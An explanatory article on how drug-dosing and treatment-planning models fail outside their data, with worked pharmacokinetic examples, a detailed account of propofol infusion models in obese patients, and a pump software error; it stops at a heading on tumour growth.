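# How treatment-planning models behave outside their data: structural assumptions, failures and safeguards

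## What treatment-planning models are and why they must extrapolate

A treatment-planning model is a set of equations that predicts how a patient's body will respond to treatment over time. Clinicians use these models, often through software or an infusion pump, to choose doses and schedules, such as the rate of an anaesthetic infusion, the daily amount of a drug that prevents organ rejection, or the timing of radiotherapy sessions. Most are dynamical models, which describe how a state, such as the amount of drug in the blood, changes from one moment to the next. Hospitals already use treatment-planning models in routine care. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, a systematic review, covers software that combines a drug model with a patient's measured drug levels to recommend a dose.

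A clinical trial typically finds a tolerable dose and then tests it in an average patient. Trials cannot cover every possible dosing scheme, which is why, according to *Optimal Control Theory for Personalized Therapeutic Regimens in Oncology*, the best schedules for radiation and cancer drugs remain largely unknown. Models are needed because they can predict the effect of a scheme that no one has tried. Such a prediction is an extrapolation because it concerns patients, doses, schedules, time spans or bodily states that the data behind the model did not cover. Such conditions are usually called out-of-distribution.

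### A drug model with one compartment

Pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body takes up, distributes and removes a drug, usually represents the body as a few connected tanks. Drug flows between the tanks and, as *A proof of concept reinforcement learning based tool* explains, the model assumes that it spreads instantly and evenly within each one. The simplest version has a single tank. For one injection into a vein, *A physics-informed neural network approach for estimating population-level pharmacokinetic parameters* gives it in two lines:

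dC/dt = −kC

C(0) = dose / V

The state, C, is the drug concentration in milligrams per litre, and the differential equation gives its rate of change, dC/dt. The two parameters are V, the volume through which the drug appears to spread, and k, the rate constant of removal. With k = 0.5 per hour, removal lowers the concentration by 1 mg/L per hour when it is at 2 mg/L, slowing to 0.5 mg/L per hour by the time it reaches 1 mg/L.

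A continuous infusion adds an input u, the infusion rate divided by V:

dC/dt = u − kC

The level now rises until removal matches input, and it settles at C = u/k. Pharmacologists often use clearance instead of k. Clearance is the volume of blood freed of drug per unit of time, and it equals k × V. A patient with a volume of 20 L and a clearance of 10 L per hour has k = 0.5 per hour. An infusion of 80 mg per hour then gives an input of 4 mg/L per hour and a steady level of 8 mg/L.

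### From the target back to the dose

That calculation went from dose to level. Planning goes from a desired level to the dose that would produce it, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. *Individualising drug therapy in intensive care* (Hannam and Anderson, 2026) describes how clinicians choose a target effect, find the corresponding concentration, and then use the drug model to find the dose. For the one-compartment model, the last step needs only two rules, given in *Propofol* (Anderson and Cortinez, 2025). The loading dose is the target concentration times the volume, and the maintenance rate is the target concentration times the clearance. With a target of 8 mg/L, the patient above would receive 160 mg at once and then 80 mg per hour. *Population pharmacokinetic modeling of tacrolimus using real-world data for precision dosing* gives a longer formula of the same kind for tacrolimus,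 a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. It calculates the dose that should leave 10 ng/mL in the blood just before the next dose.

For the many models that allow no such formula, a computer tries a large number of candidate plans and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model's prediction for it is too optimistic. Errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, so an unrestricted search drifts towards plans that the data barely cover. Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026), in *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization*, call this model exploitation. The standard guarantee against it requires that, for every patient history in the data, every candidate plan had some chance of being the one given. When doses can vary continuously over time, no dataset comes close to meeting that condition. *Medical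 world models* (2026), a review of learned patient simulators, similarly warns that a treatment policy built on a wrong simulator can amplify the simulator's bias.

Even a modest plan involves some extrapolation. The records show what happened under the treatment doctors chose, but the planner needs to predict what would happen under a different one, which is called a counterfactual prediction. In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting outcomes under an intervention always involves a shift away from the data.

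### Structure, parameters and kinds of model

In dC/dt = u − kC, k (here 0.5) is a parameter, a number that the modeller estimates from data. The model's structure specifies which quantities exist, which affect which, and by what kind of curve. It includes the assumption that removal is proportional to the level, so a plot of removal against level is a straight line. Fitting can change the slope of this line, but the line stays straight. If the real relation is a curve, the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter values can make it match the real process.

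Models differ in where their structure comes from. A mechanistic model takes it from physiology or physics and has few parameters. A black-box model, usually a neural network, is built with little knowledge of the subject and has thousands of parameters or more. One common type is the neural ODE, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. Hybrid models combine mechanistic equations with learned components. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (Metzcar, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between mechanistic and black-box models with radiotherapy. A mechanistic model of a tumour's response to a single radiation session can yield a prediction for several sessions, while a network trained on one way of dividing up the radiation cannot predict what happens under another. This is an advantage of mechanistic models, but their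 predictions may be wrong if the structure no longer holds under the new schedule.

### Four ways of leaving the data

Modellers often build a drug model on volunteers or a fairly uniform group of patients, and clinicians then apply it to children, very heavy people or the critically ill. The link between body size and dose can fail outside the original group, as happens with a lean-body-mass formula in some propofol pumps. Hannam and Anderson discuss a patient with sepsis who was receiving an antibiotic while on a form of dialysis. The patient's doctors tried one- and two-compartment models, and it remains uncertain which would better predict the dose.

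A model may have to extrapolate to a **new dose or schedule** even when the patient is typical. For example, a model built on data from single injections may have to predict the drug level after a month of daily tablets.

A model that fits early data well can fail over a longer time span. In *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy*, Shuttleworth, Lei and colleagues (2023) fit a single exponential decay to the sum of a fast and a slow decay, exp(−t) + exp(−t/10). Drug levels often decline in two parts like this, because a drug first spreads into the tissues and then leaves the body more slowly. A single decay fits well early on, but one drawn through the true values at 0.5 and 1 hours predicts about 0.03 at ten hours, when the true value is 0.37. Black-box models can fail in the same way. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological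 Forecasting* (2026) reports that neural ODEs trained on the first fifth of a simulated epidemic matched that fifth almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest, although the training data included every state of the system.

**A new bodily regime** arises when the process itself changes, as when a kidney fails or an enzyme reaches its maximum speed. This departure is the hardest to foresee because the patient's records can look no different and the dose can be ordinary. No fitting method can recover a regime that has left no trace in the data.

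The categories overlap, as a new dose can push the body into a new regime. Extrapolation does not always fail. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports neural ODEs that stayed accurate well outside their training region, in one case for five times the length of the training data, where the motion resembled motion in the training set. But a planner rarely knows in advance whether that resemblance holds.

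### Two models that agree at a low dose

Two models of the same drug can differ in how removal depends on its concentration, C, in mg/L. A linear model sets removal at 0.5C per hour, and a saturable model sets it at 5C/(10 + C) per hour, the usual form when an enzyme removes the drug. At low concentrations, 10 + C is close to 10, so the two models give nearly the same rate. At high concentrations, the enzyme is almost fully occupied, and removal in the saturable model approaches a maximum of 5 mg/L per hour.

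The level is steady when removal equals the input u. For the linear model this gives C = 2u. For the saturable model, solving u = 5C/(10 + C) gives C = 10u/(5 − u).

| Input (mg/L per hour) | Steady level, linear (mg/L) | Steady level, saturable (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 90 |
| 5 or more | 10 or more | none |

Suppose all the data come from patients at an input of 0.5, where the models differ by 11%. Ordinary scatter easily hides a difference of that size. For comparison, *Prospective population pharmacokinetic study of tacrolimus in adult recipients* found that clearance varied between patients by 42%, with a further 14% of unexplained variation in the measured levels.

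If a clinician wants a level of 8 mg/L, the linear model gives an input of 4. If elimination is saturable, the right input is 2.22, and an input of 4 will push the level towards 40 mg/L. A dose 1.8 times the correct one therefore produces five times the intended level. At inputs of 5 or more, the saturable model has no steady level. At an input of 6, the drug accumulates by more than 1 mg/L every hour for as long as the infusion runs, while the linear model predicts a stable level of 12 mg/L.

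Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, behaves this way in practice. According to the label published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, the liver enzymes saturate at high levels, and a dose increase of 10% or more can raise the steady level disproportionately and cause intoxication. The toy model reproduces the effect. Increasing the input by 10% from 0.5 raises the steady level by 11%, but increasing it by 10% from 4 raises the steady level from 40 to 73 mg/L.

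Yet a linear model can fit phenytoin data well. In *Population pharmacokinetics of phenytoin after intravenous administration of fosphenytoin sodium*, Tanaka, Kasai and colleagues (2012) fitted one to 923 measurements from 71 people who received phenytoin or a compound that the body converts into it. They knew that elimination can saturate, but judged that this was not a problem in their data because peak levels rose in proportion to dose. Peak levels are fairly weak evidence about elimination here, since the infusions took half an hour or less and the body removes little phenytoin in that time. They then simulated a dose of 30 mg/kg, although the highest weight-based dose in the patient study was 22.5 mg/kg, and concluded that it would put many children in the toxic range. Saturation would probably make that worse, so ignoring it does not weaken the conclusion.

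The study did not propose using the same model to plan daily treatment. The model's clearance for a 60 kg adult is 1.61 L per hour. With that clearance, the maintenance rule would give a dose of about 580 mg a day for a level in the middle of the therapeutic range, nearly twice the label's recommended 300 mg a day.

### Why a good fit gives no warning

In the example, fitting the model to data hides the error. If the true process is saturable and patients at an input of 0.5 average 1.11 mg/L, a modeller using a linear model will estimate k as 0.45 and match the average exactly. If each patient's level scatters by 20%, data from 100 patients give k to within about 2%, and the model predicts a level of 8.9 ± 0.2 mg/L at an input of 4. With 10,000 patients the margin shrinks to 0.02, but the true level is still 40 mg/L. The margin covers uncertainty about k assuming that elimination is linear,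 and doesn't account for the chance that it isn't.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) works through a case with the same mathematical form. The true curve was 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), and the model was a straight line whose slope should have been 0.65, the slope of the true curve at the origin. With 11 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, and with unlimited data it would settle at 0.565. Observations between 2 and 6 gave 0.529. More data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong value, and that value depended on where the observations lay.

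O'Hagan then added a flexible correction term to the line. Predictions within the range of the data became good and improved with more data. All the data were at x = 4 or below, and adding more did not improve predictions at x = 6. This is because the model was not identifiable, meaning that the data could not distinguish one parameter value or structure from another. For any slope of the line, some correction makes the model fit within the observed range, but the data do not determine how that correction continues beyond it.

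Meir and colleagues illustrate non-identifiability with a pendulum. If nobody pushes it, its swing does not depend on its mass, so no recording of free swings, however long, can reveal the mass. But the mass affects how far a push moves the pendulum. Similarly, records of untreated patients may not be enough to determine the effect of a treatment.

However, identifiability does not protect against a wrong model structure. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated cell growth under one growth law and fitted a simpler one. The fits were excellent and the growth rate estimates were precise, but the estimated rate changed with the initial number of cells, even though the simulated cells were identical in every run. A researcher comparing two such experiments would have reported a biological difference that did not exist.

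The tacrolimus study mentioned above shows that two models can have precisely estimated parameters and still disagree about dosing. It fitted a linear and a saturable model to the same patients. The linear model's clearance had a standard error of 3.6%, and the saturable model's two parameters had respectable standard errors of 6% and 13.6%. But under the saturable model, a typical patient cannot reach a steady drug level on more than 6.1 mg a day, while the linear model has no such limit.

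Data collected under different conditions does help. In the worked example, the refitted linear model predicts 4.4 mg/L at an input of 2, while the saturable process produces 6.7 mg/L. A modeller would learn more from a handful of patients at that input than from thousands more at 0.5. Shuttleworth and colleagues apply this idea by fitting the same model separately to data from different experiments and comparing the estimates. Estimates that are each precise but conflict with one another are a sign of misspecification. In medicine, collecting such data is often ethically difficult because the informative doses may be ones that no one is willing to give.

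### Small errors over time

A differential equation predicts step by step, each step starting from the level the last one reached. Schneider and colleagues prove that the gap between a plan's true and predicted cost equals the sum of the expected errors over the successive short intervals. Some errors stay small. If a linear model's only fault is that k is 10% too high, the predicted level settles about 9% too low, because a higher level speeds up removal and so limits the error.

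A wrong structure can remove this brake. In the worked example, both models start from zero with an input of 4. After one hour the linear model predicts 3.15 mg/L and the saturable one 3.29. After four hours the levels are 6.9 and 9.4, and after a day 8 and 25. The linear model overstates removal slightly at first. The drug it fails to account for raises the true level, and the higher that level, the more the model overstates removal. A doctor who checked the blood after one hour would find the level within 5% of the prediction and might well stop checking.

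The same thing can happen to a model that was right at first. Suppose a planner uses the saturable model correctly, gives an input of 2.22 and holds the patient at 8 mg/L. Liver disease then lowers the maximum removal rate from 5 to 3 mg/L per hour. If the dose stays the same, the level climbs towards 29 mg/L, but the software still uses the old parameter and displays 8. This is silent degradation, a loss of accuracy in a deployed model that triggers no error and leaves its outputs looking plausible. Only a new blood measurement or visible signs of poisoning would reveal it.

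## Propofol pumps and patients heavier than the study volunteers

Propofol is an anaesthetic that doctors inject into a vein to put a patient to sleep and then infuse throughout the operation. In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist enters the patient's details and a desired concentration, and a pump uses a drug model to calculate and keep adjusting the infusion rate. Manufacturers have sold such pumps since 1997. Absalom and Schnider (2025) report in *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* that the share of UK patients receiving purely intravenous anaesthesia rose from 8% in 2013 to 27% in 2021. About 70% of such anaesthetics use target-controlled infusion.

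The propofol concentration on the pump's display is a prediction that the pump does not check against the patient's blood. A laboratory can measure the concentration in a blood sample, but the result normally arrives too late to guide the infusion. For very heavy patients, the prediction is also an extrapolation, because the older models are based on small groups that included few such people.

### From a target to an infusion rate

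The propofol models have three compartments. The central one, with volume V1, receives the injected drug and loses drug through metabolism. It also exchanges drug with a second compartment, which fills within minutes, and a third, which takes hours. If A1, A2 and A3 are the amounts of drug in milligrams and R is the infusion rate, then:

dA1/dt = R − (k10 + k12 + k13)A1 + k21A2 + k31A3

dA2/dt = k12A1 − k21A2

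dA3/dt = k13A1 − k31A3

Here k10 is the rate constant for elimination. The others are rate constants for flow between two compartments. For example, k12 is the rate constant for flow from the first to the second. The concentration in the blood plasma is A1/V1.

To raise the plasma concentration to a target, the pump first gives a rapid dose equal to the required rise times V1. It must then replace the drug that metabolism removes and the drug that drains into the other two compartments. Setting dA1/dt to zero and solving for R gives the rate that holds the target:

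R(t) = target × V1 × (k10 + k12e^(−k21t) + k13e^(−k31t))

As the outer compartments fill, the exponential terms fade and the infusion rate approaches the target concentration times V1 × k10. Since V1 × k10 is the clearance, this is the same maintenance rule as in the one-compartment model. With typical values for a 70 kg man, elimination accounts for about 40% of the infusion at the start and 70% after an hour, so an error in k10 matters more the longer the operation lasts.

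Propofol acts in the brain, which it reaches with a delay. The models represent this with an "effect site" of negligible volume, whose concentration Ce follows the plasma concentration C:

dCe/dt = ke0(C − Ce)

A pump can target the drug concentration in the effect site instead of the plasma. It briefly raises the plasma level above the target to speed up the drug's flow into the brain, then stops the infusion until the plasma and effect-site levels meet. The size of the overshoot depends on ke0 and on how fast the plasma level falls in the model. Absalom, Mani and colleagues (2009) point out in *Pharmacokinetic models for propofol* that no method exists for directly measuring the effect-site concentration of an intravenous anaesthetic. Researchers have to infer ke0 from the timing of a visible effect, such as a change in the brain's electrical activity.

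### The Marsh and Schnider models

For two decades most pumps used one of two models. The Marsh model appeared in 1991 in a study of children. Marsh and colleagues took an existing adult model, based on three groups of six patients on constant infusions, and increased V1 to 0.228 L per kilogram without publishing a reason. *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, a systematic review by Šafránková and Bruthans (2025), found that later papers variously give the number of people whose data the model was based on as 16, 37 and 150. The Schnider model has a clearer origin in a study of 24 volunteers, 11 women and 13 men, aged 25 to 81 and weighing 44 to 123 kg.

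The Marsh and Schnider models use body weight differently. In the Marsh model, every volume is proportional to weight and every rate constant is fixed, so clearance is also proportional to weight. In the Schnider model, V1 and V3 are the same for everybody, V2 depends only on age, and weight, height and sex affect only k10. The clearances below follow from the values Absalom and colleagues list for a 70 kg man of 170 cm.

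| | Marsh | Schnider |
|---|---|---|
| Central volume V1 (L) | 15.9 | 4.27 |
| Elimination constant k10 (per minute) | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Clearance, V1 × k10 (L per minute) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| ke0 (per minute) | 0.26 | 0.456 |
| Predicted time to peak effect (minutes) | 4.5 | 1.69 |

The volumes and elimination constants differ more than threefold, but the differences nearly cancel when the two are multiplied to give the clearance, so both models call for similar maintenance infusions in a patient of ordinary build. Their doses in the first few minutes differ greatly. With a plasma target of 4 mg/L (pumps display this as 4 µg/mL), the first dose is the target times V1, or 64 mg under Marsh and 17 mg under Schnider. With an effect-site target of 4 mg/L, Absalom and colleagues' figures are 77 mg for Schnider and 172 mg for Marsh, or 98 mg if the Marsh model runs with a faster ke0 of 1.2 that other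 researchers proposed later. The first dose for the same man at the same displayed target can therefore differ tenfold, depending on the model and the type of target. Absalom and colleagues advise against using Schnider with plasma targets in almost all situations, partly because every adult would get the same small first dose, whereas anaesthetists find that heavier patients need more.

### A formula for lean mass that turns downward

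The weakness in very heavy patients comes from the way the Schnider model calculates k10. One of its inputs is lean body mass (LBM), the weight of the body without its fat. Nobody weighs this directly before an operation, so the pump estimates it from weight W in kilograms and height H in centimetres with a formula published by James in 1976. For men it is:

LBM = 1.1W − 128(W/H)²

The slope of this curve is:

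d(LBM)/dW = 1.1 − 256W/H²

The slope is zero when W/H² = 1.1/256. Body mass index (BMI) is weight divided by the square of height in metres, or 10,000W/H² in these units, so the formula peaks at a BMI of 43 for a man of any height. Above that BMI, the calculated lean mass falls with every kilogram gained. The version for women, 1.07W − 148(W/H)², peaks near a BMI of 36.

For a man 170 cm tall, estimated lean mass peaks at 68.3 kg, when he weighs 124 kg. At 200 kg the estimate is 42.8 kg, well below the 55.3 kg for a man of the same height who weighs 70 kg. Above about 248 kg it is negative. This decline corresponds to no bodily process. It occurs because the formula is a parabola, which follows the real relation well enough at ordinary weights but must eventually fall as weight increases.

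The estimate then enters the Schnider model's equation for elimination:

k10 = 0.443 + 0.0107(W − 77) − 0.0159(LBM − 59) + 0.0062(H − 177)

Lean mass has a negative coefficient here, so an estimate that is too low makes k10 too high. Substituting the James formula for a man of 170 cm gives an equation in weight alone:

k10 = 0.514 − 0.00679W + 0.0000704W²

Schnider's equation contains a weight-squared term from the James formula for lean mass, although it looks linear. At 70 kg, an extra kilogram raises k10 by 0.003 per minute, because the rise in estimated lean mass offsets most of the effect of the added weight. At 124 kg, where estimated lean mass peaks, there is no offset and the increase is 0.011. At 200 kg, estimated lean mass falls as weight rises, which adds to the effect of weight and makes the increase 0.021.

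The table shows the consequences for a man 170 cm tall and a target concentration of 4 mg/L. The infusion rates apply once the outer compartments have filled.

| Weight (kg) | BMI | LBM by James (kg) | k10 (per minute) | Schnider infusion (mg per hour) | Schnider, LBM held at its maximum (mg per hour) | Marsh infusion (mg per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 55.3 | 0.38 | 393 | 393 | 456 |
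| 100 | 35 | 65.7 | 0.54 | 552 | 552 | 651 |
| 120 | 42 | 68.2 | 0.71 | 731 | 731 | 781 |
| 160 | 55 | 62.6 | 1.23 | 1,261 | 1,168 | 1,042 |
| 200 | 69 | 42.8 | 1.97 | 2,022 | 1,607 | 1,302 |

The Marsh model gives the higher rate up to roughly 130 kg, and the Schnider model gives the higher rate above that. At 200 kg, the Schnider clearance is 8.4 L per minute, while the heart of an average adult at rest pumps about 5 L per minute. A 200 kg man has a higher cardiac output, but only part of it reaches the liver, which removes most of the propofol.

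The volunteers' data could hardly have revealed this, because the heaviest weighed 123 kg, one kilogram below the weight at which calculated lean mass peaks for a man 170 cm tall. There is also no obvious reason why more lean tissue should slow elimination. Weight and lean mass mostly rose together in the 24 volunteers, and the negative coefficient probably reflects the difficulty of separating their effects. Including the volunteers' characteristics, among them age, improved accuracy only modestly. Absalom and Schnider report a typical error of 24% for a version of the model without these characteristics and 17.4% with them.

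Other formulas for lean mass do not decrease at high weights. *Influence of obesity on propofol pharmacokinetics*, by Cortínez, Anderson and colleagues, gives one for fat-free mass, which is nearly the same quantity. For men, it is 42.92H²W/(30.93H² + W), with height H in metres and weight W in kilograms. It levels off towards a maximum, like the saturable elimination curve for phenytoin. For a man of 170 cm who weighs 70 kg, it gives 54.5 kg, within a kilogram of the James formula. At 120 kg the two differ by 3 kg, and at 200 kg the newer formula gives 85.7 kg, twice the James figure. The choice between the two formulas would have made little difference among the volunteers.

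### Two manufacturers, two limits

By 2009, the two pumps on the market that offered the Schnider model both had a safeguard for weights beyond the peak of the James curve. The Asena PK accepts the weight but holds lean mass at its maximum for that height. The Base Primea rejects the weight, and the anaesthetist has to enter one at or below the peak.

The two solutions give very different doses to the heaviest patients, although Absalom and colleagues describe them as similar. For the 200 kg man, the Asena's rule gives a k10 of 1.57 and a long-run infusion of about 1,600 mg per hour. The Base Primea accepts a weight of at most 124 kg for him, which gives a k10 of 0.76 and an infusion of 775 mg per hour. The Asena would therefore end up giving him about twice as much propofol per hour as the Base Primea, with both pumps running "the Schnider model" at the same target.

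The Asena's rule stops the lean-mass estimate from falling but leaves the rest of the equation unchanged, so each extra kilogram past the estimate's peak still adds 0.046 L per minute to the clearance. The 70 kg man's clearance averages 0.023 L per minute per kilogram. The capped model therefore assumes that each additional kilogram, most of it fat, removes propofol twice as fast as an average kilogram of his body. Absalom and colleagues considered the rule reasonable, because obese patients do need higher maintenance doses, but said it still lacked scientific evidence.

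In 2010, Cortínez and colleagues took 163 blood samples from 19 obese patients during weight-loss surgery. They pooled them with data from Schnider's volunteers and from eight very obese patients in an older study, giving 51 people who weighed 44 to 160 kg. Total body weight raised to the power of 3/4 described clearance best in these data, without a lean-mass formula. Under that rule, a man of 200 kg has 2.2 times the clearance of a man of 70 kg. The ratio is 2.9 in the Marsh model, 4.1 in the Schnider model with the Asena's cap and 5.1 without it. The 3/4 rule is also an extrapolation at 200 kg, though its curve has no turning point there.

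They then simulated a 30-year-old woman who weighed 140 kg and was 160 cm tall, with a plasma target of 3 mg/L for three hours. By the end, the infusion rate was 8.8 mg/kg/h with the Schnider model, 5.8 with the Marsh model and 5.1 with the pooled model. Overestimating clearance also distorts the predicted time of waking. The Schnider model predicted that the plasma level would fall by 80% within 8 minutes of stopping the pump, while the pooled model predicted 51 minutes. An anaesthetist relying on the Schnider model would therefore give her more drug than one using the pooled model, and expect her to wake much sooner. The simulation only compares models with one another, and her BMI of 55 was slightly above the highest in the pooled data. It shows how much the dose and predicted recovery depend on the choice of model structure, but blood samples would be needed to show which prediction is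 right.

### How researchers score the predictions

When researchers do take blood, they calculate a performance error for each sample:

performance error = 100% × (measured − predicted) / predicted

The median of these errors, called the median prediction error, measures bias. The median of their absolute sizes is the median absolute prediction error, which researchers call precision, although a lower figure is better. If five samples have errors of −30%, −20%, +5%, +20% and +30%, the bias is 5% because the high and low errors balance, but the median absolute error is 20%. Researchers commonly consider a model acceptable if its bias is within ±20% and its median absolute error is below 30%.

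These limits are loose, and because both measures are medians, they don't show how large the errors are in the worst-predicted patients. They also apply only to the kind of patient tested. Studies of very obese patients have been small. *Performance of propofol target-controlled infusion models in the obese* (2014) compared five models in 20 patients with a BMI above 35. *The Effective Effect-Site Propofol Concentration for Induction and Intubation* (2012) used two models in 66 morbidly obese people and called extrapolating the models to this group controversial.

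One of the more informative tests concerned the Marsh model. Anaesthetists had noticed that entering the full weight of a severely obese patient produced a large first dose and often a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Many therefore entered a lower weight, using a formula from the anaesthetist Frédérique Servin:

input weight = ideal weight + 0.4 × (actual weight − ideal weight)

Albertin and colleagues tried this in 20 obese patients. Predictions were good for the first 20 minutes, but levels measured after 40 minutes were well below those predicted. Cortínez and colleagues report that the median bias over the whole study was −32.6%, ranging from −53.4% to −2.5% between patients, so every patient had less propofol in the blood than the pump displayed.

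This pattern arises because the Marsh model makes both the volume that governs the first dose and the clearance that governs maintenance proportional to the same weight. Obesity raises the clearance but hardly changes the volume. Entering a low weight therefore makes the first dose about right but the maintenance dose too small, while entering the true weight makes the first dose too large and the maintenance dose about right. No single input weight can correct both doses, so the model is misspecified for these patients.

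### A model built on a thousand people

One remedy is to collect data from a much wider range of patients. The Eleveld model, published in 2018, draws on 30 studies, with more than 15,000 concentration measurements from 1,033 people, who ranged from newborns to 88-year-olds and weighed from under 1 kg to 160 kg. It scales volumes and clearances to body size without the James formula and adjusts them for age. It also has a setting for whether the patient is receiving other anaesthetic drugs, such as opioids.

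*Prospective clinical validation of the Eleveld propofol pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model in general anaesthesia* (Vellinga, Hannivoort and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on new patients, with 25 each in groups of children, adults, older people and obese adults. Chatzistavridis, Gkiouliava and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in a review of how the model suits anaesthesia with few or no opioids. The median absolute error was below 30% in all four groups, and the bias was within ±20% in all but older people. Their bias was −27%, which by the usual sign convention means that measured levels were typically about a quarter lower than predicted.

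This is a success for obese adults, because one model now passes in a group for which the Marsh model needed an altered weight as input. But on these measures it was no more accurate in that group than the older general models or one built specifically for obese adults, and it was less accurate than Marsh and Schnider in the elderly. The model's data extended to age 88, so extrapolation in age does not explain its failure in older people. A wide range of data does not guarantee that a model's structure is right throughout that range.

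The setting for other drugs may be part of the explanation. Switching it on lowers the model's clearance by about 10% at age 35 and 18% at age 70, and shrinks the third compartment by 38% and 62% at those ages. Both changes raise the predicted concentrations. If the adjustment is too strong in old age, measured concentrations would be below the predictions, as Vellinga and colleagues found. They could not separate this from other causes, because every patient received opioids and so had the setting on.

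Absalom and Schnider advise that the model should probably not be used above a BMI of 40. Some manufacturers instead set a maximum weight of 160 kg, the highest in the data. A man 170 cm tall has a BMI of 40 at 116 kg, so a pump with only the weight limit would allow the model to be used for him at up to 160 kg, which is 44 kg above the recommended maximum.

For the same dose, the effect-site concentration that a pump displays also depends on the model it uses. Tănase, Hainăroșie and colleagues (2025), in *A Clinical Comparative Study of Schnider and Eleveld Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Models*, randomly assigned 25 people with sleep apnoea to sedation with one model or the other. The two groups needed almost the same amount of propofol to reach a similar depth of sedation, 124.2 mg with Schnider and 123.6 mg with Eleveld, but the displayed concentrations at that point were 3.3 and 2.1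 mg/L. An anaesthetist used to one model who keeps the same target on the other will therefore give a different dose.

That may be one reason for a less favourable result in *Schnider and Eleveld Models for Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion Anesthesia* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2023). The study monitored 78 women during breast surgery for burst suppression, a pattern in which the brain's electrical activity stops for seconds at a time because anaesthesia is very deep. It occurred in 28.2% of the women on the Eleveld model and 5.1% of those on Schnider. Among women aged 65 and over, the rates were 31.6% and 4.5%. The anaesthetist on duty used whichever model they knew best, so differences in practice may account for part of the gap. Total doses did not differ significantly between the groups.

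Absalom, who helped to develop the Eleveld model, and Schnider, after whom the older model is named, doubt that better models would help patients much. Patients differ more in how they respond to a given concentration than in how their bodies handle the drug, and adequate anaesthesia can require anywhere from 2 to 6 mg/L. In an analysis of 4,584 patients, according to Šafránková and Bruthans, patient characteristics explained only 10.2% of the variation in the targets that anaesthetists ended up using. Absalom and Schnider attribute many complications to omitted safety checks and poor knowledge, and would put the effort into training. For most patients this seems right, since an anaesthetist who watches the patient can correct a moderate error by changing the target. It is less convincing for very heavy patients, for whom the error in k10 can be several times larger than ordinary variation.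 A formula that fails in a few such patients would barely change an average over thousands of routine operations.

### The right model with the wrong weight

In 2024 the Jules Gonin Eye Hospital in Lausanne adopted B. Braun's Space+ pumps, which run the Eleveld model. The anaesthetist Nicolas Milliet was preparing a 63-year-old man, 173 cm tall and weighing 100 kg (BMI 33). For an effect-site target of 4 mg/L, the pump calculated a first dose of 162 mg. This seemed too low to Milliet, so he entered the same details into TivaTrainer, a separate simulation program, and got 192 mg.

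*Identification of an error in the implementation of the Eleveld model* (Milliet, 2025) describes the search for the cause. Milliet contacted the manufacturer and worked with Frank Engbers, who developed TivaTrainer, and Hernán Boveri. They first ruled out a mix-up between the model's settings with and without opioids, and then a fault in the formula for ke0. Next they entered a hypothetical 40-year-old man, 170 cm tall, into both the pump and the simulator and raised his weight step by step. The doses agreed closely up to a BMI of 30. Just above that, the pump's dose dropped abruptly, and the gap between the two doses widened as the weight increased.

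The Eleveld equations change smoothly with weight, so a sudden drop suggested that the software was switching to a different rule. The obvious candidate was Servin's formula, the workaround for the Marsh model. When the investigators put Servin's reduced weight into the simulator for every BMI above 30, its doses closely matched the pump's. The small remaining differences probably arose because there are several formulas for ideal weight and the investigators had to pick one. The manufacturer's technical team then consulted Douglas Eleveld, the model's developer, and confirmed the error.

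With the ideal-weight formula that Milliet used, Servin's formula as given above reduces the 100 kg patient's weight to about 81 kg. Milliet's letter prints a version that removes 40% of the excess weight instead of 60%, which gives about 87 kg. The imaginary man reaches a BMI of 30 between 86 and 87 kg. At 86 kg the pump would use his real weight, but at 87 kg it would calculate as if he weighed about 74 kg, or 79 kg with the letter's version. The Eleveld model already allows for obesity, so the software was correcting for it twice.

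This was an implementation error because the software did not carry out the published equations. The James formula in the Schnider model is a structural error because the equations themselves are wrong for some patients. Even a pump that implements them correctly will reproduce the error. Comparing a pump with an independent simulator can reveal an implementation error before anyone treats a patient. To find a structural error, researchers need blood samples from the patients in question, since the pump and the simulator would both calculate the same wrong dose.

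Blood samples might well have missed the error in Lausanne. The pump's dose was 16% below the correct one, and a bias of that size would fall within the accepted ±20%, so the faulty pump could have passed a clinical study of moderately obese patients. The screen would not have shown the error either, because the pump also used the reduced weight to calculate the concentration it displayed.

The earliest pumps contained a second processor, which estimated the concentration from the volume actually delivered and shut the pump down if its estimate disagreed with the first processor's. The later, more open designs that Absalom and colleagues describe have only one processor. A second processor would not help if both received the same wrong weight, but it can catch a fault in the arithmetic or the motor. Such faults do happen. An earlier notice from the German medicines and devices regulator,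 BfArM's *Safety Notice for Injectomat TIVA Agilia Syringe Pump, Fresenius Kabi*, reports an unexpected 5 ml dose during target-controlled infusion, which the manufacturer traced to its software. With propofol at the common strength of 1%, that would be 50 mg.

Milliet calls for stricter certification of pump software and a central place for clinicians to report discrepancies as part of surveillance after sale. The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA) has since warned its members, in *Propofol pump software error*, that they may be unknowingly underdosing patients with a BMI above 30. The manufacturer has acknowledged the fault. Milliet's letter and the college's alert both describe the corrected software as planned, but neither gives a release date.

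## Tumour growth equations and the drug doses they recommend

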